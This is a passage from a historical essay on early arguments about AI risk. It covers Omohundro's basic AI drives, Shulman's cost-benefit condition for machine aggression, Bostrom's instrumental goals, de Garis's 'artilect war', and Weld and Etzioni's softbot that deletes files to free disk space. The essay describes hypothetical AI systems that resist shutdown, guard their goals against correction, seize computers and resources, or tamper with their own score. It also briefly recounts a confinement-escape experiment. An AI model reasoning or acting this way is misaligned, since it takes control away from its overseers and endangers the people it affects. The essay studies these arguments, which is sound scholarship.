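The blog post's objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, which have never tried to stop anyone from closing them. But the post takes Omohundro to be describing existing AI, while he wrote about "sufficiently advanced AI systems" that can model the effects of their actions. His robot has to model the fact that it runs on a computer, that the computer needs power, and that a person can cut it off. The objection therefore limits the argument to machines that plan in the real world. It is less reassuring about a system that manages computers,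 because such a system has to account for programs being stopped.

Researchers who look for these drives in existing AI systems have to distinguish them from imitation. A language model might resist shutdown because it learned from human writing, in which many people and fictional robots fight for their lives, without any calculation about its goal. The chess example suggests that researchers could distinguish the two explanations by varying how shutdown affects the task. A system with Omohundro's drive should resist when shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task, and cooperate when shutdown would help.

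### Keeping the same goal

Omohundro thought that a machine would guard its utility function even more closely than its hardware. If somebody offered to turn the chess robot into one that plays draughts, the new robot might be content, but it would win no chess games, and the present robot judges the offer by how many chess games it would win. In the November talk, Omohundro compared this to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. The person may foresee a blissful future as an addict and still reject it, because it looks terrible by his present values.

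It is unclear whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational in the ordinary sense if it has a goal and fails to take the means to achieve it. Suppose a robot's goal changes from playing chess to playing draughts, and it plays chess before the change and draughts afterwards. It always pursues the goal it has at the time, so it is hard to say when it makes a mistake. Philosophers call this the timing problem.

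A defender of Omohundro can answer that the mistake, if there is one, comes before the goal changes. Omohundro's utility functions rank whole futures. A robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible over ten years already cares about year nine, and it would win fewer of them if it let somebody turn it into a draughts player. This answer doesn't work for a robot that wants only to make a good move now, because that robot has no reason to care what it will want tomorrow. The drive to keep a goal therefore depends on the goal reaching far enough into the future.

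People don't always protect their goals from change, either. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, knowing that he will come to value the child for its own sake, though he doesn't particularly value it yet. He may have a deeper goal that includes becoming a parent, in which case Omohundro's rule still holds. But if we can always explain a change by finding a deeper goal, the rule doesn't predict very much.

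Omohundro allowed three exceptions in March 2008. All of them arise because a machine has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world:

- A utility function may refer to itself. A machine might value, for example, the total time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. It would do best by changing what it has stored.
- Storage may be expensive. A machine might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use.
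- A machine in a conflict may gain by changing its goals where others can see it. If it comes to value revenge for its own sake, even at a cost to itself, its threats become believable and may deter an attack. Omohundro credited this exception to Carl Shulman.

Omohundro thought the first two unlikely to matter in practice. He also discussed an apparent exception, in which the machine tampers with its own score. A chess robot presumably has a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can simply increase the number and stop playing. Tampering achieves nothing if the goal is to win actual games, so the danger depends on how the goal is written.

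### From four drives to a longer list

At the summit, Omohundro named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Efficiency means getting more out of the same resources. He used it to derive a rule for dividing a resource among the parts of a system. If two programs share a computer's memory and one would speed up more than the other when given a little extra, the machine should move memory to that program until both would gain equally from a little more. He also applied the rule to bodies, where a larger heart competes for space with larger lungs.

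Omohundro thought most of the frightening scenarios came from the drive to acquire resources. Suppose a machine can use 10 units of energy to collect 100 units from a forest, and has no preference about whether the forest exists. It gains 90 units for its goal and loses nothing it values. It would leave the forest alone only if collecting the energy took too much energy, or if its goal gave the forest some weight. Omohundro extended this reasoning to outer space, where most resources are, and remarked that a chess machine would want to build a spaceship.

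Creativity was the reassuring drive on Omohundro's list. He thought that a search for new ways to increase utility could give rise to music, love or poetry. This seems to me the weakest part of the talk, because he gave no reason why any of those would be useful to a machine whose utility is the number of chess games it wins.

The 2008 paper has a longer list. Its abstract adds drives for a system to model its own operation, improve itself, clarify its goals and behave more like a rational economic agent. It also separates protecting the utility function from protecting the machine, and it leaves out creativity. Most of the five goals in Bostrom's 2012 list match Omohundro's drives.

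| Omohundro's talk, 2007 | Omohundro's paper, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
| Self-preservation | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Included in self-preservation | Protecting the utility function and the system that measures utility | Goal-content integrity |
| Acquisition | Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition |
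| Assumed from the start | Self-modelling and self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement |
| Creativity | Not in the abstract | None |

Omohundro wanted designers to choose such machines' utility functions with great care, but he did not conclude that the machines should go unbuilt. He compared the designers to the founders of the United States, who wrote down the rights they wanted and then devised a constitution to protect them. In the November talk he also proposed property rights for machines and reliable punishment for breaking the rules. He argued that even a psychopath behaves well if he expects to lose more by a crime than he can gain.

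That proposal makes the danger depend on a comparison, which Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, took up. A machine will prefer aggression to cooperation if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

where *p* is the chance that aggression succeeds, *S* and *F* are the utilities of success and failure, and *C* is the utility of cooperation. Suppose the chess robot can expect 20,000 wins by cooperating, a million if it seizes the world's computers, and none if it tries and fails. Aggression then pays at any chance of success above 2 per cent. If success would bring only 22,000 wins, because the robot has little use for more computers, the chance has to exceed about 91 per cent. Shulman accordingly suggested building systems whose demands for resources are cheap to satisfy. A drive towards acquisition can therefore exist without leading to catastrophe, and an argument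 that ends in catastrophe also needs a claim about how powerful the machine is.

### What Bostrom took from him

Bostrom acknowledged Omohundro's work and wrote that "the underlying idea is the same", but he objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people file their tax returns to help them avoid trouble, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

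Bostrom also made the claim more cautious. Omohundro had written of "almost all systems", while Bostrom's thesis is that many agents are likely to pursue these goals because they are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He also gave exceptions for each goal. For example, an agent with a reliable adviser may not need more intelligence itself, and one that arrives late may find that its competitors have already taken the resources.

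He took the argument about resource acquisition further than Omohundro had in his talks, however, when he considered a superintelligence without rivals. Such a machine could eventually colonise much of the reachable universe by launching a single self-copying probe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to defend it. Humans would be in danger because they might threaten the machine and because it could use them as raw material.

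Bostrom's general claim therefore cannot count as a separate discovery of premise 3. Of Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom, at most the first two could have found it independently.

### What contact he had with the institute

The earliest dated version of Omohundro's argument is his talk of 9 September 2007. He told the audience that he had already written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix. He posted that paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), on 5 October, but the version on his website is a revision from January 2008, so we can't use it to establish what the paper contained before the talk.

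By then he was in contact with the Singularity Institute. The announcement *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) lists him as a speaker alongside Yudkowsky. On stage, he introduced Good's intelligence explosion by recalling that "Eliezer" had mentioned it. On 1 October, in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Omohundro (2007) described himself as a member of the institute's advisory board but didn't say when he joined. According to *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009), the institute also interviewed him that month.

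None of these documents records a meeting before 2007, but there were opportunities for one. Timelines Wiki reports that the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and held its first summit at Stanford in May 2006. *Creating Friendly AI*, which has a section on convergent subgoals, had been online since 2001. It is unknown whether Omohundro had read it by September 2007.

The conference where Omohundro presented *The Basic AI Drives* in March 2008 was also linked to the institute through Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher. Goertzel wrote in April 2007 that he was helping to organise it (Goertzel 2007, *Announcement*). He became the institute's director of research the same year, according to Timelines Wiki, and co-edited the volume that contains Omohundro's paper.

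At that conference, Omohundro said that comments from several people there, "particularly" Shulman, had led to additions to the paper. In August 2005, Shulman had played the keeper in one of Yudkowsky's experiments on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement, and had let the "AI" out. EA Forum's *Carl Shulman* records that he was once a research fellow at the institute, but gives no dates. He belonged to its wider circle by March 2008, but whether he held a post there at the time is unknown.

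Shulman's comments cannot account for the whole argument. The September talk already contained the four drives and the machine's protection of its utility function, and the November talk mentioned utility functions that refer to themselves. Shulman is known to have contributed the exception about revenge and other additions that Omohundro did not identify in his talk.

### How independent he was

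Omohundro's argument includes all five premises but gives them unequal attention. He relied largely on Good for the claim that machines could far exceed human ability. He assumed that a machine could have almost any goal, and warned that, as in stories about genies, what people ask for may not be what they want. He argued at length for premise 3, without which the chess robot would be harmless and he would have no warning to give. He also said that ordinary humans would not be powerful enough to control such machines, and he warned in his 2007 abstract of "widespread destruction", which is less definite than extinction.

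On premise 1, Omohundro and the founders had a common source in Good. On premise 3, the differences between Omohundro's argument and Yudkowsky's suggest that Omohundro reached it independently. Yudkowsky reasoned directly from goals to subgoals, while Omohundro argued from vulnerabilities and the expected utility theorem. Yudkowsky's exceptions included a machine whose goal is to end itself, whereas Omohundro's concern how a machine stores its utility function. If Omohundro had been copying Yudkowsky, he would probably have kept the more obvious exceptions.

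Von Neumann's economics, which every graduate student in the field learns, is another possible common source. Like Malthus's work for Darwin and Wallace, it supplied the tools but not the conclusion. Generations of economists used those tools without concluding that a chess program would resist being switched off.

This evidence is stronger for Omohundro having worked out his own derivation than for his having thought of the conclusion unaided, since a person can hear that machines will protect themselves and then find a new proof of it. A draft from before his first contact with the institute would settle the matter. Without one, late contact is the most plausible grade for premise 3, but contact in drafting is possible, so he counts as unknown under the rule for unsettled cases. Only the exception about revenge is a clear case of derivation, based on his own account.

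His testimony is fairly good evidence, though limited. He named Yudkowsky and Shulman in public at the time, when there was little credit to dispute, and in the transcripts of these talks he does not claim to have been first. He also did not adopt the institute's whole outlook. In 2011 he said he was "not a proponent" of the singularity as a concept, because he preferred slow and careful development of the technology.

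The institute's role in spreading the argument is easier to establish than its role in the idea itself. Omohundro already had his own argument by the 2007 summit, where the institute gave him a chance to present it. He said about 1,000 people and more than 40 media outlets attended.

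## De Garis's artilect war

In *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008), published in the same volume as Omohundro's 2008 paper, the Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that a war late in this century would kill billions of people. The war would be between humans who want to build "artilects", his word for machines vastly more intelligent than people, and humans determined to stop them. De Garis had been publishing versions of this forecast since 1989, eleven years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

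### A builder of artificial brains

De Garis grew up in Sydney, studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and worked for computer companies in Europe. At 40 he decided to take a doctorate in AI in Brussels. He tells the story in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book-length web text that came out four years before the printed book of the same name.

De Garis specialised in breeding neural networks, or networks of simulated brain cells. In an early experiment, he encoded each network as a string of 2,048 bits, which set the strengths of the 256 connections among 16 artificial neurons. Each network moved a pair of simulated stick legs, and he measured how far they walked. He copied the strings that produced the best walking, made random changes and swapped segments between them, and repeated the cycle until the legs walked properly. He usually didn't try to find out how the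 winning networks worked.

In 1993, at a laboratory in Kyoto, de Garis began announcing that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. The machine his collaborators built could evolve a network in seconds and had room for about 75 million neurons, but in 2001 he admitted that he still had no artificial brain to show. He moved to the Starlab laboratory in Brussels and then to Utah State University, where the student newspaper, the USU Statesman, reported that he had lost his machine in the dot-com crash. His last post was at Xiamen University in China. Danaylov (2012) reports in *Hugo de Garis on AI* that he retired in 2010.

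### Five versions in twenty years

De Garis made the argument before the hardware existed. In his *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), he predicted that the politics of the next century would center on whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the question.

In May 1989 he also wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) for a philosophy journal. He compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about nuclear war when they first learned that uranium atoms could split. He added that an atomic bomb at least has the advantage of being "totally stupid". The paper already describes a military conflict between the "Cosmists", who want artilects, and the "Terras", who oppose them. One remedy it discusses is a world government strong enough to enforce a ban. The other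 is to send the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their machines and suffer the consequences, though he saw that the artilects might come back.

*Wired* interviewed de Garis in 1997, and Finney (1997) summarised the interview for the Extropians mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. By then de Garis expected the Cosmists to flee into space and the Terrans to pursue them there. In the 2001 web text the war kills billions, which he called "gigadeath". The printed book followed in 2005. In the 2008 paper the war begins on Earth with a Terran coup.

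De Garis also came to expect artilects later. In 1990 he was thinking of a period 20 to 50 years ahead, but in 2001 he didn't expect true artilects within the 30 to 40 years he thought he had left to live.

### A trillion trillion times the brain

The 2008 paper starts with an estimate of computing capacity. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at most about 10 bits a second, so the brain performs at most about 10¹⁶ bit operations a second. De Garis then imagined a hand-held device that stores one bit on each of its 10²⁴ atoms and switches each bit in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. He also considered a computer the size of an asteroid.

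| | Parts | Operations per part per second | Total, reworked | De Garis's total (2008) | His total divided by the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held device | 10²⁴ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid 1 km across | about 4 × 10³⁷ atoms | 10¹⁵ | about 4 × 10⁵² | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

His hand-held figure is ten times too high on his own assumptions, and the web text gives the correct 10³⁹. The asteroid figure is reasonable for a rock about a kilometre across. But *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) gives an asteroid 10³⁶ atoms and 10⁵⁵ operations a second, when that many atoms would yield only 10⁵¹. Errors of this size hardly matter to an argument that involves trillions of trillions, although they suggest he didn't check the numbers very carefully.

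The forecast of one bit per atom by about 2020 failed. The highest-capacity fingernail-sized memory cards on sale that year held a terabyte, or about 8 × 10¹² bits, so they used more than a billion atoms per bit. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but they needed a scanning tunnelling microscope and extreme cold.

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would not have been enough anyway. A chip is nearly flat, and a 10-centimetre square one atom thick contains only about 10¹⁷ atoms. Storing 10²⁴ bits at one per atom would take about ten million such layers. De Garis was counting on molecular manufacturing to build in three dimensions and on "reversible" computing, which avoids erasing information, to keep the result from overheating, but neither follows from the trend in chips.

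Even a device that met the forecast might not be very intelligent, because a better method can matter more than an enormous increase in speed. For example, a chess program might examine every possible line of play, with about 35 legal moves in each position. A computer 10²⁴ times faster would let it search only about 16 moves further ahead, counting both players' moves, because the number of lines multiplies by 35 with each move.

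De Garis acknowledged in the essay that speed and size are prerequisites for massive intelligence but don't guarantee it, and he noted in the 2008 paper that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but far from intelligent. He expected brain science to supply the missing design once molecule-sized robots could explore living brains. Yet he headed the section with the estimate "Capacities 10²⁴ Times Above Human Levels", as if hardware alone determined intelligence. Premise 1 requires a much smaller advantage, because a machine could be dangerous if it were merely much better than people at planning and engineering. The failure of the 2020 forecast therefore does little to weaken the premise.

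### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

The Cosmists' case in the 2008 paper has six parts. Three are about what is worth doing: humans are tiny in a universe of a trillion trillion stars, building artilects could satisfy religious feelings without superstition, and creating a higher form of being is humanity's destiny. The other three are predictions that curiosity, economic interests and military rivalry will make artilects very hard to stop. A Terran could accept all three predictions without thinking that anyone ought to build artilects.

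The web text has a better argument for the Cosmist side. De Garis imagined a visitor to Earth three billion years ago who altered all bacteria so that they could never evolve into larger organisms. There would have been no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. He thought that a ban on artilects would cause a similar loss, even if artilects went on to kill billions of people. He admitted that humans are too stupid to know what the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven would be. But if nobody can predict what artilects will care about, there is no basis for confidence that they will create anything valuable. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, would also be a vastly superior intellect, and it would fill space with paperclips.

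The Terrans reason that artilects might come to see people as pests. They can't quantify this risk, and the only way to reduce it to zero is never to build the machines. De Garis also expected Terrans to have more emotional motives, such as horror at children who have become part machine.

The third group, the Cyborgs, hope to avoid the conflict by adding artificial components to their own brains until they become artilects. De Garis thought this naive because it would require everyone to change at the same rate. He calculated that an implant of a few cubic centimetres would do about 10²³ times as much processing as the brain around it. A Terran would think that a mother who gave her baby such an implant had killed the baby and replaced it with an artilect. This objection depends on his hardware forecast. If implants improve memory or attention by modest amounts over several generations,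 there is no moment when a patient clearly stops being human, and it becomes hard to say who belongs to which camp.

### The first strike

Humans can no longer defeat artilects or advanced Cyborgs once they exist, so the Terrans start the war before then. In the 2008 paper, they seize a world government and begin killing Cosmists by the million. The Cosmists have expected this and armed themselves.

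The Terrans justify the attack by comparing numbers of deaths. Suppose there are ten billion people and a purge would kill five million. The purge then saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points. But if the Cosmists fight back and five billion people die, the attack has to lower the chance by more than 50 percentage points. In de Garis's scenario the Cosmists follow the Terrans' arguments closely and prepare for war, so the second calculation applies. The Terrans might still attack because they fail to see this, panic, or think extinction is nearly certain, but the comparison of deaths no longer requires them to attack.

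A world government would also reduce the military rivalry between the United States and China, which de Garis thought would be the strongest force behind artilects. He argued that neither country could risk letting the other build smarter soldier robots. If a world government is likely by the middle of the century, as he wrote in the 2008 paper, that rivalry should weaken decades before the war. The government could also inspect laboratories and imprison people who break a ban, which is roughly what the Terrans in the web text threaten to do. De Garis never showed why the Terrans would have to resort to mass killing.

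De Garis derived his death toll from a graph of major wars, with one million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If deaths keep growing at the average rate between 1815 and 1945, a major war in 2090 would kill between 4 and 17 billion people. The graph includes only three wars. It leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the mid-nineteenth century and would break the steady rise. The graph also isn't evidence about artilects, because de Garis called gigadeath the typical toll of any major war late in this century, and the same trend would predict billions of deaths in a war over religion or water.

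His remaining evidence was the votes he held after his lectures, when he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but the result was usually between 40 and 60 per cent, and he concluded that the issue would divide people bitterly. He gave no counts, and people who attend a lecture on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity. An even vote also doesn't show that people feel strongly. He reported that most people, like himself, were "highly ambivalent", and ambivalent people seem unlikely to fight a war of extermination. In the web text he also admitted that he had exaggerated the contrast between the camps "for dramatic effect".

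### A catastrophe that needs no artilects

In the arguments of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, a machine causes the disaster by pursuing its goal. In de Garis's main scenario, humans kill one another over whether to build the machine, and they may do so before it exists. The war could happen even if artilects would have been perfectly kind, provided that enough people feared otherwise. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on premise 3. It doesn't require premise 2 to be true either, as long as the Terrans go on believing it.

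In the 2008 paper, the Terrans can't rule out that the machines themselves will be a threat. De Garis argued that a brain has a quadrillion connections, far too many to design by hand, so builders will have to evolve artilects as he evolved his walking legs. Nobody will then understand the result well enough to predict its behaviour. In the web text, the Terrans say testing won't help, because a machine might become superintelligent during the test.

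This is a serious argument for caution, and it applies to any system that people train without understanding it. But unpredictability doesn't make hostility likely. To connect the two, de Garis compared humans to mosquitoes, which people swat without hesitation. People swat mosquitoes because they bite, and ignore many other insects. To know whether artilects would kill us, we would have to know what they wanted and whether we were in the way. Premise 3 addresses that question.

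He had come closer to answering it in 1990. An artilect that experiments on its own structure and keeps the changes that work can judge most changes by its goals, but it has no higher standard for judging a change to the goals themselves. De Garis suggested that the only test left might be survival, as in evolution. Offspring machines might then refuse to let their parents switch them off, and a growing population of immortal machines would use up scarce resources. He saw three ways out: fewer experiments, replacing old machines with new ones, or migration into space. He also feared that the artilects' "moral circuits" might change until, during a shortage of materials, they decided to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species.

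In 1990, de Garis derived both self-preservation and competition for resources from natural selection among machines that change themselves at random. Omohundro derived them from planning, and his chess robot would refuse to change its goals at random. If Omohundro is right about how advanced machines would treat their goals, de Garis's mechanism would never start.

| Premise | De Garis, 1990 | De Garis, 2008 |
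|---|---|---|
| 1. Far beyond human ability | yes | yes |
| 2. Goals need not match ours | yes, because "moral circuits" may change | partly, because nobody can predict them |
| 3. Most goals favour resources and self-protection | partly, through selection for survival | no |
| 4. Loss of control | yes | yes |
| 5. Catastrophe | yes, through war or extermination | yes, mainly through war |

### The critics, and the man himself

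Ben Goertzel, who later co-edited the volume containing the 2008 paper, wrote an admiring profile, *Hugo de Garis*, while de Garis was at Starlab. He praised the hardware but found the political forecast "much less convincing", and thought another world war would more likely be about religion, money or national pride. He still called the dilemma over building such machines "real and inescapable". Goertzel objected to the claim that artilects would outweigh every other cause of conflict, and de Garis had little evidence to answer him with except the audience votes.

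Other critics objected to the style. Chris Malcolm dismissed the story as entertainment for the popular media, and Fandom's *Hugo de Garis* quotes the roboticist Kevin Warwick, who made alarming forecasts of his own, calling it a "hellish nightmare" like those in the *Terminator* films. De Garis and Warwick had debated in Zurich in March 2000. Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* cites an account of the debate whose title describes de Garis, the Cosmist, firing the war's "First Shot" at Warwick, the Terran. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described the book as a religious apocalyptic scenario, according to the wiki article *Hugo de Garis*. De Garis himself called Cosmism a "scientist's religion". The resemblance to prophecy may explain why he found the story gripping, but it doesn't make his forecast wrong, so the objections to his reasoning matter more.

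For about ten years de Garis presented both sides without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to choose when he would not. He then declared himself a Cosmist. In the 2001 essay he wrote that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than failing to create artilects. He also said that part of him was Terran, that he lay awake worrying, and that he dreaded being remembered as the "father of gigadeath". He kept building artificial brains because he thought they would be useful and harmless for another 30 to 40 years, and he wanted the public to have time to stop people like him.

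De Garis worked hard to publicize his ideas. In the 1980s he had campaigned for men's liberation in the European media, making more than 150 appearances by his own count, and he wrote that this had taught him how to promote an ideology. He tried to persuade Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher, to write a book on artilect ethics. Singer answered that he couldn't tell where the ideas fell between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". De Garis expected intellectuals to be debating the subject vigorously by 2010, and Danaylov reports that de Garis later expected a Hollywood film to make it mainstream by 2014.

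The attention didn't produce a field of research, likely in part because De Garis's argument gave engineers who accepted it no technical problem to work on. He thought that no moral code built into a machine would survive the machine's experiments on itself. That left only the choice between building artilects and banning them, which philosophers could debate.

### His sources and contacts

De Garis's earliest texts date from 1989, so he can't have taken the argument from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or their organisations, or from Vinge's 1993 paper. These dates come from the publications themselves rather than from later memories.

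De Garis owed something to Good, at least indirectly. The subtitle of the 1990 paper refers to the "Ultra Intelligent Machine", almost exactly the term that Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) quote from Good. De Garis also described smarter machines redesigning themselves ever faster until they reach a "take-off point". He called it naive to expect artilects to obey "with docility", which recalls Good's condition that the machine be docile. The paper's references don't include Good, but they do include popular books on computing, such as Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro*, and De Garis may have met the idea in one of those. Either way, the grade for premise 1 is common source.

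The roboticist Hans Moravec's influence on de Garis is harder to establish, and the grade here is unknown. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* presents intelligent machines as humanity's successors, but the 1990 paper doesn't list it as a reference. Finney noticed the resemblance in 1997, but he also pointed out that Moravec expected the machines in space to leave Earth alone for some time, whereas de Garis expected violence much sooner.

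A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" had already appeared in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where it kills half the population. There is no evidence that de Garis had read the novel by 1989, but the idea had been in print for more than a century, so the grade for the war is also unknown.

De Garis opened his 1990 paper with the revival of neural networks and progress in microelectronics, which he said had turned the artilect from a "science fiction pipe dream" into a real possibility. This supports the view that changed conditions prompt people to make such arguments. It is weaker support for the view that they prompt people to make the same argument, because the danger he inferred from those conditions was a war between humans.

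De Garis could also have influenced the founders. The writer Damien Broderick told the Extropians list about the brain project in November 1996, in *de Garis brain project* (Broderick, 1996), and a year later he recalled a "flurry" of discussion there. Anders Sandberg, later Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, complained in the thread *Re: Hugo de Garis* that de Garis was exaggerating and might worsen the conflict he feared by presenting it in such a "cartoonish manner", but credited him with at least trying to think ahead. Yudkowsky and Bostrom used the same list, so they could have read about the artilect war there before either published the texts that made the argument famous.

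## Warnings from within academic AI before 2010

Besides de Garis, four AI researchers or pairs of researchers published forecasts or warnings about AI before the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, too early for either founding organisation to have influenced them. Hans Moravec predicted that robots would be humanity's successors. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop software agents from doing harm, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended a textbook by asking what would happen if AI succeeded, and Kevin Warwick warned of rule by machines. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that value human happiness. By 2010, Russell and Norvig had expanded their question into several pages on human extinction.

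### The softbot and the full disk

Weld and Etzioni worked at the University of Washington on "softbots", programs that carry out a user's instructions on a computer. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), they imagined a user who tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The softbot does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. In another example, a robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

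They took their title from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The law raised four questions for them:

1. How can one define "harm" formally?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computing?
3. What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
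4. When should it stop a person from harming herself?

They worked on the first three for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They assumed that the agent knows the starting state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. They then defined two kinds of constraint:

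- `dont-disturb(C)`: if C is true in W₀, it must be true in every Wⱼ.
- `restore(C)`: if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

Here C is a condition, W₀ is the world before the agent acts, Wⱼ is the world after action *j*, and Wₙ is the world after the last action. The agent checks C separately for each file or object that C covers.

To protect documents, a user can give the softbot a `dont-disturb` constraint with the condition "this file is on tape, or it exists on the disk". Suppose the softbot considers deleting `paper.tex`, which is not on tape. Deletion would make the condition false, and the planner has four possible responses:

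1. Disavow the harm, if it was already there at the start. This fails because the file still exists.
2. Confront it, by avoiding the circumstances in which the action does damage. This fails because deletion removes the file in all circumstances.
3. Evade it, by adding another action. The softbot can copy the file to tape first.
4. Refuse the action and look for another way to free some space.

The softbot therefore archives the file or leaves it alone. If it could meet the target only by destroying valuable files, it should refuse the user's order.

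A `restore` constraint is weaker. A softbot that searches old mail may have to uncompress some files, and under this constraint it must then compress them again. But if the user's order can't be carried out without leaving a file uncompressed, the order takes priority. Weld and Etzioni called an agent that obeys the first kind of constraint "safe" and one that obeys the second "tidy".

They had considered giving the agent a utility function instead. That would let it weigh one harm against another, but in the worst case it would have to examine every possible plan to find the best. Their planner stops once it finds a plan that reaches the goal and obeys the constraints. This makes it closer to Bostrom's machine that stops when the result is good enough than to Omohundro's maximiser.

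A constraint protects only what somebody thought to write down. The softbot could cut `paper.tex` to zero length. This would destroy the text, but the condition would remain true because the file would still exist. Weld and Etzioni asked whether constraints like these were the right way to represent harm. They also doubted that anyone could easily formalise the second half of Asimov's law, since an agent that must prevent all harm might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

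This illustrates premise 2 on a small scale, because the user's order leaves out most of what the user cares about. The other premises are missing. The softbot isn't more capable than its user, it doesn't try to gain resources or avoid being stopped, and the damage is a lost document or a road accident.

Weld and Etzioni also gave a different reason to act, warning that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. That gives engineers a motive to work on safety even if agents can never do much damage. But the motive disappears if customers tolerate agents that occasionally delete files, whereas an argument from extinction doesn't depend on their tolerance. A person can accept the first argument and reject the second, as Etzioni did. In 2016 he wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* arguing that experts did not regard superintelligent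 AI as a threat to humanity.

Weld and Etzioni's call did lead to further research. In 2002, two computer scientists at the University of Southern California published a response that dealt with teams of agents whose actions have uncertain results. They introduced four types of safety constraint, some forbidding a behaviour and others requiring one, proved that their algorithm obeyed them, and tried it in a working system. This was progress on the problem Weld and Etzioni had posed, and it didn't require thinking about machines more intelligent than people. The association that hosted Weld and Etzioni's 1994 talk didn't convene a panel on the long-term future of AI until 2008.

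### Moravec's heirs and Warwick's masters

Hans Moravec ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He had been writing about thinking machines since at least *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), and his 1988 book *Mind Children* made him the best-known advocate of the view that robots will inherit the future.

Moravec gave a short version in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). He estimated that a computer needs about a billion operations a second to do the work of a human retina, and ten trillion to do the work of a whole brain. Desktop computers of the time performed about a million, so they had to become ten million times faster to match a brain. He thought machine calculation improved a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate the speedup would take about 47 years, which agrees with his own estimate of "less than fifty".

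Moravec expected robots to develop as animals had. He wrote that the first generation would have the brain power of a reptile and the personality of a washing machine. The second would learn from "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and the third would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before trying them. He expected robots that could also reason to arrive between 2030 and 2040. After 2050, their successors could replace people in every essential task, including running companies and doing research.

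In this forecast, people lose control gradually, without being defeated, because the machines are so useful. Production moves into space, and Earth becomes a nature preserve that the machines subsidise. Humans who are dissatisfied with this can have a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer.

Moravec largely welcomed the prospect. He called the machines "the children of our minds" and expected them to share our goals. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes a blunter passage from *Mind Children* about humanity's fate, in which the human race has been "swept away by a tide of cultural ...".

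His optimism depends on rejecting premise 2, but he didn't reject it consistently. Early in the 1991 essay he predicted that robots would slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own". If so, they might have no reason to keep maintaining a nature preserve. A parent can be glad to be outlived by a child who cares about some of the same things, but Bostrom's paperclip maker wouldn't care about any of the things that matter to the people who built it.

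Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines* in 1997. The British edition's subtitle was a prediction that a new race of robots would rule the world. Warwick argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines more intelligent than humans would dominate humans for the same reason. He imagined a 2050 in which machines treat people much as people now treat farm animals.

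Moravec and Warwick thus both thought machines were likely to take over by the middle of the twenty-first century, but they disagreed about whether to welcome it. They disagreed partly because Moravec expected the machines to be heirs that share human goals, while Warwick expected masters with interests of their own.

Neither Warwick nor de Garis had a general argument about machines' goals. Warwick's analogy is open to the objection that humans dominate cattle because they want meat and milk, and it doesn't explain what a machine would want from people. He later put more effort into another response, joining the machines, and de Garis would have classed him as a Cyborg for it. In 1998 Warwick had a chip implanted in his arm that opened doors in his department, and in 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in his arm.

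### A question at the end of a textbook

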